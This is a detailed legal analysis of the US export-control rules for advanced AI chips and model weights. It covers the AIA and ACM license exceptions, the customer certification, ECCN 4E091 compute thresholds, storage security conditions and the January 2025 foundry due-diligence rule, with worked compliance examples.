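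The overlap causes more trouble in the reverse case, a German company's data center in Singapore. Its location made it ineligible for AIA. Paragraph (A)(2) again presumed approval, this time because of the company's German headquarters. Paragraph (B) applied because the chips were going to Singapore, which did have a cap. Once Singapore had used its allocation, (B) would have pointed to denial despite the presumption of approval in (A)(2). If (A)(2) prevailed, allied companies could have obtained licenses beyond a country's cap.

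That result is doubtful because BIS had created another route for such companies. A company from Tier 1 could apply to become a Universal Validated End User, which would let it build data centers in most of the world under a single authorization. It could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. These limits would have served less purpose if the same company could exceed them by applying for ordinary licenses.

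### A Chinese-owned company in Japan

A company in Tokyo whose ultimate parent is in Beijing met AIA's location condition but not its ownership condition. It was ineligible for LPP and ACM for the same reason. Its suppliers needed a license to send it data-center chips, as they had since November 2023.

The review policies overlapped in this case too. Under the January 2025 text, BIS presumed denial because the parent was in China, but the wording of (A)(2) also covered the case because the chips were going to Japan. Hardly anyone would have expected approval, since BIS had said it was not changing its strict rules for China, and a presumption of approval would have defeated the purpose of checking parent companies.

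The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later revised the paragraph on China and Macau, in January 2026. Under the version in force that June, if an application meets the criteria of more than one policy, the policy in that paragraph applies. This resolves the Tokyo case in favor of denial. It doesn't resolve the case of the Singapore company in Frankfurt, which has no connection with China, Macau or another D:5 country.

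The Tokyo company did not benefit when BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, because the license requirement for such companies is older than the rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

With the January 2026 revision, BIS began reviewing applications case by case for chips below certain limits, such as Nvidia's H200, if the buyer was located in China or Macau and the applicant met further conditions. The policy does not mention Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Read literally, an application to send H200s to the Chinese-owned company in Tokyo would face a presumption of denial, even though one to send them to Shanghai could receive case-by-case review.

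## What could an allied buyer not do with the chips, and when could it receive model weights?

An allied company could use AIA chips for nearly any lawful purpose of its own, including training the most powerful AI models. The certification it signed mainly restricted its dealings with companies located, headquartered or ultimately owned outside Tier 1. The allied company could not sell them the chips or let them rent the chips to train the largest closed models. AIA also let companies based in Tier 1 receive the weights of such models if they stored the weights securely, and they could receive weights in many more countries than chips.

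### The three promises

In the certification, as eCFR gives it, the buyer promised that without BIS's authorization it would not

- pass the chips to an end use or end user that Part 744 of the EAR prohibits,
- pass them to any entity located or headquartered outside Tier 1, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered outside it, or
- use them to rent computing power to such an entity for training an AI model covered by ECCN 4E091, a new code for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

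The first promise added little because Part 744 already applied to the buyer. That part contains the EAR's controls on particular users and uses, including the Entity List. Signing would mainly have made it harder for the buyer to plead ignorance.

The second promise covered transfers within a country as well as exports. A German carmaker could not sell surplus servers to the Munich subsidiary of an Indian company, or send them to its own subsidiary in Mexico. The worldwide license requirement already applied to both kinds of transfer, so this promise also largely repeated existing law.

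The third promise restricted infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which export rules had largely left alone. An IaaS customer rents servers in someone else's data center and runs its own software on them remotely. Because the chips do not move, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) calls this a significant loophole and says BIS hoped to close it by making the exceptions conditional on not selling IaaS to users from China and similar countries.

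The promise covered customers from Brazil and Poland as well as China, but only when they were training a model covered by 4E091. Under AIA, a Chinese company could still have rented the chips for a smaller training run, unless Part 744 prevented it.

Outsiders could also rent the chips to run finished models (inference). They could use even the most advanced models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model without holding its weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the diffusion rule put no new restrictions on API access. Customers that met the Tier 1 tests could rent the chips for training runs of any size.

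BIS's introduction to the rule described the third promise as a ban on renting outsiders access "sufficient to train" a covered model. Under that wording, a cloud company might have had to refuse a large cluster to an outsider that only wanted to run a chatbot. But the certification itself refers to access "for training" such models, so the test was the customer's purpose, and the size of the cluster was only evidence of that purpose.

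In its guidelines for validated data-center operators, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed fine-tuning, or further training, of a finished covered model using up to 25% of the original training operations. The AIA certification contained no such allowance. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would normally be covered too, because BIS also counted the original training. Read literally, the certification therefore held ordinary AIA buyers to a tighter limit than validated operators.

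### Which models ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS chose to control model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model and more easily remove the safeguards its developer built in. A thief can also copy weights, unlike chips, and send them anywhere instantly.

ECCN 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. BIS set the threshold there because models below it were already in use around the world and available from foreign developers. In January 2025, BIS knew of no model above the threshold with published weights.

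BIS explained how to count operations with the example of a simple network with N parameters. Each piece of training data takes about 2N operations to pass forward through the network and another 4N to pass back through it, the step that works out how to adjust the weights. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes

operations = 6 × N × D

By this formula, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion pieces of data (roughly words or parts of words, for a language model) takes 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 40 trillion pieces takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

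A run of this size needs many chips. At 40% of its theoretical 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 16,000 H100s, about the number at which an exporter had to send BIS the buyer's certification, would take six months to perform 10^26 operations. A thousand would take eight years. A cloud company could therefore have told from the size of their orders that most of its customers were not doing such a run.

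4E091 could cover a model whose own training run fell below the threshold, because BIS also counted some of the computation behind synthetic training data. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. For example, if a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished text from a model with unpublished weights that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, neither training run reaches the threshold. But the new model's total is at least 1.2 × 10^26, so 4E091 covers it.

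The code did not cover published weights, however much training had gone into them, or versions that others had developed from published models with limited extra training. The regulation limited that extra training to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a 25% alternative, whichever was higher, though BIS's introduction gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25.

The last exclusion was for closed models weaker than the best published one. BIS would estimate how many operations a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. It added that the figure should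 not fall as training methods improved, so the threshold could only stay the same or rise.

To claim this exclusion, a developer had to rely on guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model. Its own tests were not enough. BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* sets out the procedure for such requests. It refers to an "average" of benchmarks, while the ECCN refers to an "aggregate", and neither text names the benchmarks.

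The control also applied to weights trained abroad. If a Dutch company had trained a covered model in the Netherlands on AIA chips, the weights would have been subject to the EAR because the chips were. The company could have kept using the weights there, but it would have needed a license or an exception to send them to another country. Gibson Dunn expected few closed models to fall outside this provision, since nearly all advanced chips depend on US technology. It also doubted whether foreign developers would know about the rule or comply with it.

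### A Brazilian customer of a Dutch cloud company

A cloud company headquartered in Amsterdam, with no foreign parent, might receive several thousand servers under AIA. One of its customers might be headquartered in São Paulo.

The Brazilian customer first asks to rent servers to run a model that it has trained itself. The Dutch company can agree, because the third promise concerned only training. If the customer wants to run someone else's closed model covered by 4E091, the Dutch company can still rent it the servers, but giving the customer a copy of the weights would require a license. The model's developer could avoid the license requirement by keeping the weights under its own control and offering the customer an API.

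Next, the customer asks for 20,000 H100s for five months to train a new model. That is enough for about 10^26 operations, so the Dutch company has to ask what the customer is planning. If the run will stay below the threshold, and synthetic data does not push the total above it, the company can rent out the chips. If the model will be covered, the company needs BIS's authorization first. The same applies if the customer signs through a subsidiary in Amsterdam, because the promise also covers companies whose ultimate parent is outside Tier 1.

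The customer could split the run between the Dutch company and another provider. Each provider would then be renting out chips for training a covered model, but might not see enough of the work to realize it. The customer might also say it intends to publish the weights. 4E091 does not cover published weights, but these would be unpublished throughout training, and the rule made no provision for a planned release. The Dutch company would have been wise to ask BIS.

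Finally, the customer offers to buy the servers. The second promise rules out this sale without BIS's authorization, whether the servers go to São Paulo or stay in the same hall in Amsterdam. For a sale to Brazil, BIS would have reviewed the license application with a presumption of approval until Brazil's country cap was used up.

LPP, the exception for small orders, might have allowed a small sale to Brazil without a license. Using LPP could arguably count as having the authorization that the promise required, but the certification did not address this. LPP did not cover transfers within a country, so it could not have been used for a sale inside the Netherlands.

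The customer could get much of the benefit of ownership by renting the same servers exclusively for several years. The certification allowed this as long as the customer did not use the servers to train a covered model.

### Who could receive model weights

AIA was the only license exception for weights covered by 4E091. It allowed an exporter to send them to an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1, as long as the recipient was outside Macau and the D:5 countries and would store the weights in a facility that met certain security standards. The recipient did not have to sign the certification, which applied only to hardware.

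The location condition for model weights was much looser than the one for chips. An American developer could have placed its weights in the Dutch company's data center in São Paulo, although AIA did not allow anyone to send chips there. BIS explained that US developers might need to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service. Brazilian companies could have used the model through an API.

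The ownership condition was also looser for weights, perhaps by accident. Both the recipient and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in Tier 1 to receive chips, but the regulation joins the two conditions with "or" for weights. Read literally, AIA allowed an Amsterdam company with a parent in Beijing to receive the weights of an advanced model, but not the chips to run it. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, and its introduction to the rule says that AIA was unavailable for weights if the recipient's ultimate parent was headquartered outside Tier 1.

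Under the EAR, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. BIS exempted such access to model weights from the license requirement if the person was a permanent, regular employee of a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1. A Brazilian engineer on the staff of a San Francisco developer could therefore work with its weights without a license.

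### The storage conditions

The security standards came from paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, which the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote for validated data-center operators. AIA applied them to any facility storing the weights, whether or not its operator was validated.

- Paragraph 14 covers the data center. It has to meet a standard consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for commercial cloud services handling its unclassified data, along with nine additional controls. An accredited outside assessor has to attest to this every year. The server area can have no windows, and the site needs either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
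- Paragraph 15 covers computer security. The operator has to follow guidance from US security agencies, log how people use its systems, and keep the weights on devices that no other organization uses. It also has to limit how fast data can leave through every interface that gives access to the weights, even indirectly.
- Paragraph 18 covers staff. The operator has to vet everyone with access and run a program to detect insider threats. It should not give unescorted access to people on US sanctions lists or to former employees of the governments, militaries or intelligence services of Macau and the D:5 countries. People who have worked for companies from those places need extra vetting.

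To limit data leaving the facility, the operator had to restrict any interface to a narrow, well-defined API if someone could extract the model weights through it in six months or less. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it in six months requires only about 127 kilobytes per second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so the requirement would have applied to most general-purpose connections.

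Companies did not have to comply with these three paragraphs until 15 January 2026, eight months after the compliance date for most of the rule. Before then, it seems an exporter could have sent model weights under AIA to a facility that did not yet meet their requirements.

### Weights stored inside Tier 1

BIS's introduction and the regulation differ on whether the storage conditions applied within Tier 1. The introduction describes one permission for sending weights to entities in Tier 1 and another for sending them to Tier 1 companies elsewhere. It says the security conditions were meant to protect models in destinations with a heightened risk of diversion. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the same account, and Gibson Dunn wrote that Tier 1 countries would generally face no restrictions on access to weights.

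The regulation does not contain the first of these permissions. Its general grant for Tier 1 covers chips and related software and technology, but not weights. Weights appear only in the paragraph with the storage conditions, which has no exception for facilities in Tier 1. BIS wrote there that AIA "also" authorizes weights, which suggests that it left out the basic permission by mistake, thinking it had already granted it.

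The difference would have affected a Dutch research company that wanted to receive an American model and store it in Rotterdam. The regulation required a facility that met the standards in all three paragraphs, while according to the introduction the company needed no special facility. The introduction probably reflects what BIS wanted more accurately, but an exporter cannot rely on a permission that is missing from the regulation. The safe choices were to meet the standards or apply for a license, which BIS would have reviewed with a presumption of approval, according to the introduction.

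### Red flag 28

A cloud company could also become involved in an unlawful export of weights without exporting anything itself. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists warning signs that a customer may be planning to break the rules. The diffusion rule added red flag 28, which applies when a company provides computing services to help train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside Tier 1.

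Suppose the São Paulo company has a subsidiary in Delaware, which rents servers in Virginia to train a covered model. The chips stay in the United States, so the American provider has not used AIA or made the promises it requires. Once training ends, though, the subsidiary can send the weights to Brazil. If it does so without a license, BIS may treat the provider as having aided and abetted a violation.

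The provider should therefore ask whether the customer intends to export the model. If the customer does, the provider has to apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to get one before exporting. As with any red flag, if the provider goes ahead without resolving its suspicions, BIS may treat it as having known about any violation.

A red flag creates a duty to inquire, which is a lighter burden than the third AIA promise. The provider in Virginia could have accepted the Brazilian company's training run after asking about its plans for the weights. The Dutch company would have needed BIS's authorization to accept the same run on AIA chips, even if the weights would never leave the Netherlands.

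## How did ACM let chips move through design, manufacture and storage?

ACM let companies transfer advanced chips, and the technology for making them, from one stage of manufacture to the next without a license. It covered shipments of any quantity to every country except Macau and those in Group D:5. ACM did not apply when the buyer planned to use the chips for computing, so the final sale needed separate authorization.

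### Why manufacturers needed more than AIA

Suppose a California company sends a chip design to a foundry (a contract chip factory) in Taiwan. The chips then go to Malaysia for packaging, to Vietnam for assembly into servers and to Singapore for storage. Under the worldwide license requirement, all four transfers needed authorization, even though no server had been sold yet. AIA could not have covered the last three because Malaysia, Vietnam and Singapore were outside Tier 1. It would not have covered sending the design to Taiwan either, because it excluded the technology for developing and producing chips.

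Individual licenses are poorly suited to this work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a purchase order or equivalent contract with each application for chips, and in most cases planned to license no more than the quantity ordered. But a packaging plant does not buy the chips it handles, and a manufacturer often makes chips before it has found buyers for them. Applicants also had to file separately for each country with a cap. BIS would have presumed approval for most of these applications, at least until a cap was used up, so the main burden on manufacturers would have been delay and paperwork.

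### What a recipient could do with the items

The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.28 License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)*. A shipment had to meet these conditions:

- The recipient was a "private sector end user", which excludes companies that a foreign government controls.
- The items were for development, production or storage, before they went to the ultimate end user.
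- They were not going to Macau or a D:5 country, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one.
- The finished items were ultimately for customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries, unless BIS had authorized something else.
- The exporter kept an account of the items entering and leaving each facility.

Unlike AIA, ACM did not require the recipient to sign a certification or the exporter to send the recipient a notice with each shipment. The exporter still had to be right about the recipient's ownership and plans, so a careful exporter would have asked for a written statement anyway.

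Elsewhere in the EAR, BIS defines "development" as all the stages before serial production, including design work, prototypes and pilot runs. It defines "production" as all the stages of manufacture, including assembly, inspection and testing. Design offices, test laboratories, board makers and server assemblers could therefore have received chips under ACM, as well as foundries.

ACM covered storage only before the items went to the ultimate end user. It would not have allowed delivery to an Indian cloud company that wanted to keep servers in its own warehouse until its data center was ready, because the company was already the ultimate end user. An independent warehouse in India could have held the same servers for the seller, but the seller would then have needed a license to hand them over. ACM did not limit how long items could stay in storage, and the seller did not need a buyer when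 it shipped them.

The condition on final customers is less clear, because BIS specified where they could be located but didn't mention where they were headquartered. A Chinese cloud company's data center in Malaysia is outside the D:5 countries, so chips for it seem to meet the condition. The temporary general license that preceded ACM had explicitly excluded such customers.

Another paragraph of ACM may also rule out making chips for the Chinese company. It bars shipments to any consignee if the "ultimate consignee" has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS defined that term for AIA but not for ACM. If it means the final customer, no plant could have used ACM to make the company's chips, but a plant could have done so if the term means the plant receiving the shipment. The difference would rarely have mattered, since delivering the finished chips to the Chinese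 company required a license that BIS presumed it would deny.

The words "unless otherwise authorized" made an exception for sales that BIS had approved. If BIS had licensed a sale of chips to a customer in China, plants in other countries could presumably have used ACM while making those chips.

### The ban on training AI models

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its introduction to the diffusion rule that nobody could use ACM if the ultimate end use was training an AI model. The regulation does not contain this ban. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) also omits it and describes ACM only by its permitted purposes.

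The omission usually makes no difference, because a company that trains a model is not developing, producing or storing chips. If a Vietnamese assembler had kept 50 finished servers to train a model for inspecting circuit boards, it would have become an end user and its supplier would have needed another authorization. But running a model for an hour to check that a server works is testing, which is part of production, and the "ultimate end use" is still the customer's.

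The ban could have mattered to companies that use AI chips to design other AI chips. ACM allowed exports "for" the development of eligible items, which seems to cover a design office in Bangalore that wanted 2,000 advanced chips to simulate its next product. The regulation could be read to also let the office train a model that lays out circuits, because the model would be a tool for developing chips. BIS's introduction suggests that this was not allowed. Only the regulation is binding, but an exporter would have been unwise to rely on this reading without asking BIS first.

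### Items covered by ACM and AIA

| Items | AIA | ACM |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips (3A090.a) | Yes | Yes |
| Boards and servers containing them (4A090.a and others) | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker chips (3A090.b) and computers containing them | No | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory (3A090.c) | No | Yes |
| Software for advanced chips (3D001) | Yes | Yes |
| Technology for developing and producing chips (3E001) | No | Yes |
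| Technology for the computers that contain advanced chips (4E001) | Yes | Yes |
| Weights of the most advanced closed AI models (4E091) | Yes | No |

From 16 January 2025, both exceptions also depended on who had designed some of the chips. Neither covered chipmaking equipment.

The most important difference between the two exceptions was that only ACM covered the technology for making chips. To have a chip made, its designer sends the foundry the layout of every layer and other production information. AIA allowed a supplier to send any number of finished chips to Taiwan, but a designer needed ACM or a license to send this information to a foundry there, even though Taiwan is in Tier 1.

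BIS did not explain why it left 3E001 out of AIA. It may have wanted chip technology to go only to companies that would use it to make chips, which AIA did not require. The omission had a side effect on public research. A French state laboratory could have received finished AI chips under AIA, but neither exception would have let an American company send it the technology to develop a chip, because AIA did not cover the technology and ACM did not cover the laboratory. The same problem would have applied to a university that was not a commercial firm.

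The older ACA exception already allowed most shipments of weaker chips, but it did not cover the technology for making them (3E001). ACM's main addition for these chips was to let a designer send that technology to a Vietnamese plant as well.

Including high-bandwidth memory in ACM seems to have had no effect. This memory needed a license only if it was going to Macau or a D:5 country, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one, and ACM excluded those same shipments. BIS may have listed all of entry 3A090 for simplicity.

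### Reaching Vietnam and the Gulf

For ACM to cover chips sent to Vietnam and the Gulf, it also had to be on a separate list in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) of the EAR, which sets out the exceptions available for advanced chips going to restricted destinations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added ACM to the list without qualification, but added AIA only for model weights. An exporter could therefore use ACM to send advanced chips to a plant in Vietnam (D:1) or the United Arab Emirates (D:4). Without this addition, the list would have blocked ACM in Vietnam, where electronics companies do a great deal of assembly. The list also covers D:5 countries, but ACM's own terms excluded them.

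### Companies that governments control

Under ACM, the recipient had to be either an individual not acting for any government or a commercial firm "not wholly owned by, or otherwise controlled by any government". Neither restriction covered ties to the US government, so a company it wholly owned could have qualified.

BIS did not define "controlled" in ACM. A small government stake is not enough to disqualify a company. Taiwan's government, for example, owns about 6% of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, which would not normally count as control. A company whose largest shareholder was a state fund with a 35% stake would be much harder to classify.

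GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker headquartered in New York State, is a useful test case for ACM. Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, is the company's largest shareholder and held roughly four fifths of the shares when BIS issued ACM. Mubadala sold shares worth about $1.8 billion in May 2026, according to *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented the fund.

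The notice does not give the number of shares, but the lowest share price implies a maximum. In the year to August 2026, that price was $31.59, according to Google, at which $1.8 billion would buy about 57 million shares. GlobalFoundries' *Form 6-K* (2026) lists about 549 million shares outstanding at the end of June, so Mubadala sold at most about 10% of the company in that deal. It probably still owns roughly two thirds.

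On those figures, GlobalFoundries would probably not have qualified for ACM. No government wholly owns it, but a shareholder with two thirds of the votes can normally choose the board. The company could have argued that "controlled" means directing the business, and that Mubadala is only an investor. But the definition also treats a firm as including its parents, its subsidiaries and its parents' other subsidiaries, and Mubadala, the parent, is wholly owned by Abu Dhabi's government.

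The part about sister companies could have surprised some firms. For example, if a private Malaysian group owned a packaging plant and a minority share in a subsidiary controlled by the Malaysian government, a strict reading might have disqualified the plant because of that subsidiary, even though the government had no say in running the plant. A more sensible reading is that BIS meant to consider the ownership of the group as a whole, but the wording does not make this clear.

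GlobalFoundries would have met ACM's other ownership condition, because the United Arab Emirates is not a D:5 country. It would not have met AIA's, because its ultimate parent is outside Tier 1. Both exceptions could therefore have been unavailable for its plant in Dresden, even though the company is headquartered in the United States. Its suppliers would have needed individual licenses for advanced chips and chip technology, though BIS would have presumed approval for shipments to Germany.

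In January 2025 this would have made little practical difference, because GlobalFoundries did not manufacture the leading AI processors. It moved closer to that business in October 2026, when it agreed to make a component for TSMC that links AI processors to memory, as reported in KSL's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC*. Production will increase in New York in the first half of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). Work in New York does not involve exporting anything to GlobalFoundries, so ACM's definition would not affect it. The definition would matter if the company did similar work at its Singapore plant and needed controlled chips or technology there.

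Fitzgerald (2026) reported that month, in *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal*, that the US government was due to take a further 4% of the company. That stake would not count against GlobalFoundries under ACM, but it would not offset Mubadala's control either.

### Counting items in and out

Exporters, reexporters and transferors using ACM had to maintain a "system of distribution" that let them account for how many controlled items entered and later left each facility. They had to update each facility's records at least every six months. They did not have to send the records to BIS, but they had to keep them in case BIS asked for them.

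BIS put this duty on the supplier, though the plant had most of the information. A foundry that sent dies to Malaysia would have needed the packaging company to report how many chips it had finished and shipped. If the packaging company had then sent the chips to Vietnam under ACM, it would have become a reexporter, with the same duty for the Vietnamese plant. Two foundries supplying the same Malaysian plant would each have kept records, but perhaps neither would have seen the plant's total stock.

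BIS asked for a count of items, not their TPP, and counts are hard to reconcile when the items change form. A packaging plant may combine one processor die and several stacks of memory into a single chip. Some dies also fail. If 25,000 dies enter the plant and 24,000 chips leave, the other 1,000 dies might be scrap, unfinished stock or stolen goods. ACM did not mention scrap, but a company would have had to record it to account for every item.

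ACM required updates only every six months, so a plant that turns over its stock every month could have handled six batches between them. Chips missing from the first batch might have been resold long before anyone compared the totals. Many manufacturers already count valuable parts much more often, and for them the requirement would mostly have meant sharing existing records with suppliers.

ACM's export filing code was C74. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73*, the filing system would accept this code for chip technology and all three types of item in 3A090, and for any destination except Macau and the D:5 countries. None of the listed checks covered whether a recipient was private or what it planned to do with the items.

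BIS would have learned very little from the code about a chip made in Asia. As with AIA, shipments from outside the United States needed no filing, and a design sent over a network does not normally need one either. For manufacturing, BIS gave up most of the information it had wanted from the worldwide license requirement in return for records it could inspect on request.

### From California to a warehouse in Singapore

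Suppose the California company designs a chip with the same TPP as an H100, about 15,800. It owns the chips until it sells them, and it meets the condition on designers. The foundry, the plants and the warehouse belong to private companies with no headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The California company plans to sell servers only to customers outside those places.

| Movement | Items | Total TPP | Authorization |
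|---|---|---|---|
| California to Taiwan | Design files and production technology (3E001) | None | ACM |
| Taiwan to Malaysia | 25,000 processor dies | 395 million | ACM |
| Malaysia to Vietnam | 24,000 packaged chips | 379 million | ACM |
| Vietnam to Singapore | 3,000 servers with eight chips each | 379 million | ACM |
| Singapore to Germany | 3,000 servers | 379 million | AIA |
| Singapore to India | 3,000 servers | 379 million | Individual license |

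The California company is the exporter for the first movement. Technology has no total processing performance (TPP), and ACM does not limit how many chips the foundry can make from the design.

The foundry is the reexporter when it ships the dies to Malaysia. The dies have never been in the United States, but they are subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. Before shipping, it has to be satisfied that the packaging company is private and that the final customers will be outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The foundry probably knows little about those customers, so it depends on what the California company tells it.

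The plant in Malaysia also needs high-bandwidth memory, which might come from South Korea. That shipment needs no license or exception. The plant combines the memory with the dies, rejects 1,000 of them and sends 24,000 finished chips to Vietnam.

Vietnam is in Group D:1, so this shipment depends on ACM being listed in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii). The Vietnamese company mounts the chips on boards and builds the boards into servers, which counts as production. It then sends the servers to Singapore for storage, which ACM permits. If the warehouse had belonged to a logistics company controlled by Singapore's government, the shipment to Singapore would have needed a license.

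Neither the warehouse nor the California company can connect the servers and rent them out while they wait for a buyer. Renting out computing power is not storage, even if the servers never leave the building.

### Why these shipments did not count toward country caps

If ACM shipments had counted toward the cap of 790 million TPP per country, this one batch would have used half of Malaysia's cap and almost half of Vietnam's and Singapore's. All three countries would have had less room for chips of their own, although none of them kept any of the servers. A second batch would have nearly filled all three caps.

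The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in its introduction to the rule that ACM shipments did not count toward the country caps. It planned to measure the caps by adding up the TPP of the items it had licensed for each country, so items shipped under an exception, without a license, would not be included.

The exemption also fits the purpose of the caps, which BIS described as limits on a country's installed base, meaning the computing power in place there. Chips on an assembly line are not yet part of that base. BIS said that chips would stop counting once they were relocated or resold, but it planned to track the caps through the purchase orders in license applications, which record chips arriving but not leaving. Without the exemption, a country with large packaging plants and few data centers could have appeared to have reached its cap.

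### The final sale

If a German company with no foreign parent buys all 3,000 servers, the seller can ship them from Singapore under AIA. The buyer first signs the certification, which the seller sends to BIS because the order is above the reporting threshold. If the seller had found this buyer earlier, it could have shipped the servers straight from Vietnam to Germany under AIA.

An Indian cloud company cannot receive the servers under AIA because India is outside Tier 1. ACM does not apply either, because the company will use the servers for computing. The seller therefore needs a license, which BIS would presumptively approve because the order takes up 48% of India's cap and no other orders have used the rest. For an order of up to 212 servers, the seller might have been able to use the exception for small orders instead.

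If the Indian buyer is instead a manufacturer that installs the servers in cooled racks, tests them and sells the finished systems to customers in Europe, its work is production. The seller could therefore use ACM for the whole order, and none of it would count toward India's cap. The manufacturer would then need its own authorization for each sale. Identical shipments to the same city could fall under different rules, depending on what the recipients planned to do with the servers.

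Selling servers already in Singapore to a buyer there would still have required a license. The sale would have been an in-country transfer, and ACM covered only transfers for development, production or storage. The servers would have started to count toward Singapore's cap when BIS licensed the sale.

ACM probably would not cover the German company sending a faulty server back to the plant in Vietnam for repair. The EAR's definition of production does not mention repair, which BIS treats as part of an item's "use". RPL, an older exception for servicing and replacing equipment, is among those available for Vietnam and would have been the more natural choice. But the return might have broken the German company's AIA promise about transfers outside Tier 1, so repairing the server in Germany would have been safer.

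## How did the chip-designer rule of 16 January 2025 narrow both exceptions?

On 16 January 2025, the day after it published AIA and ACM, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, separate from the diffusion rule, that limited which chips the two exceptions covered. An advanced chip qualified only if its designer was on a list of companies BIS had vetted, or was based in a friendly country and let the foundry report its orders to BIS. The rule also made foundries and packaging companies treat most modern logic chips as advanced AI chips unless they had specific evidence to the contrary. Companies have had to comply with this rule, which Morrison Foerster calls the Foundry Due Diligence rule, since 31 January 2025.

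### Why BIS looked at designers

Before this rule, foundries largely had to rely on the designer's figures for a chip's TPP and performance density. BIS noted that contracts can forbid a foundry to examine the design files, and that performance is hard to work out from those files. A foundry that does not package the chip may never see the finished product, so a customer could order a die that appeared to have modest performance and have another company build it into a much more powerful package.

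In October 2023, BIS gave foundries a warning sign, red flag 19, for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds, so a dishonest designer could avoid the red flag by staying below 50 billion.

BIS wrote that this risk was "not hypothetical" but named no case, though the press had reported one. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, although US rules had long barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Reuters then reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the Huawei product. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. In a companion rule in January 2025, BIS added 16 entities to the Entity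 List, 14 in China and two in Singapore, and Sophgo was among them.

AIA and ACM would not have been available to Sophgo, because it was Chinese. But a foundry that believes a chip is below the thresholds sees no need for an exception. Most of the 16 January rule therefore concerns how foundries classify chips, and only a small part amends the exceptions.

### The presumption

Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company that ships an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The term covers logic chips made with 16/14-nanometer or newer processes, or with non-planar transistors, including the processors in ordinary smartphones. The data center presumption rules out ACA, the exception for chips such as those in gaming cards.

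Distributors and server makers do not have to make this presumption, and it does not apply to finished computers and boards. A foundry or packaging company can overcome it in three ways:

- An approved or authorized designer provides a data sheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are too low for 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
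- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The text does not mention 2028, so under a literal reading the limit would drop back to 30 billion that year. BIS more likely meant 35 billion to apply until 2029.

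The foundry or packaging company can estimate the count for each die with a simple formula:

approximated transistor count = transistors per square millimeter × die area

It then adds up all the dies in the package that use the advanced processes. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, a 250-square-millimeter die counts as 25 billion and passes, but two such dies in one package count as 50 billion and fail. For comparison, an H100 has about 80 billion transistors. The formula uses the highest density the process allows, so it can greatly overstate the real number. In a close case, the company can make a better estimate from the design's layout file.

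Transistor count is a crude guide to AI performance. A large network chip might have 40 billion transistors and almost no TPP, and its designer would have to use the first route, which has no transistor limit. BIS chose transistor count because foundries and packaging companies can together check it without relying on the customer.

The third route, as published, also has no condition on location. A foundry could not overcome the presumption by packaging chips at its own plant in China, but an approved packaging company apparently could do so at its plant there. Amkor, one of the approved companies, has a plant in Shanghai.

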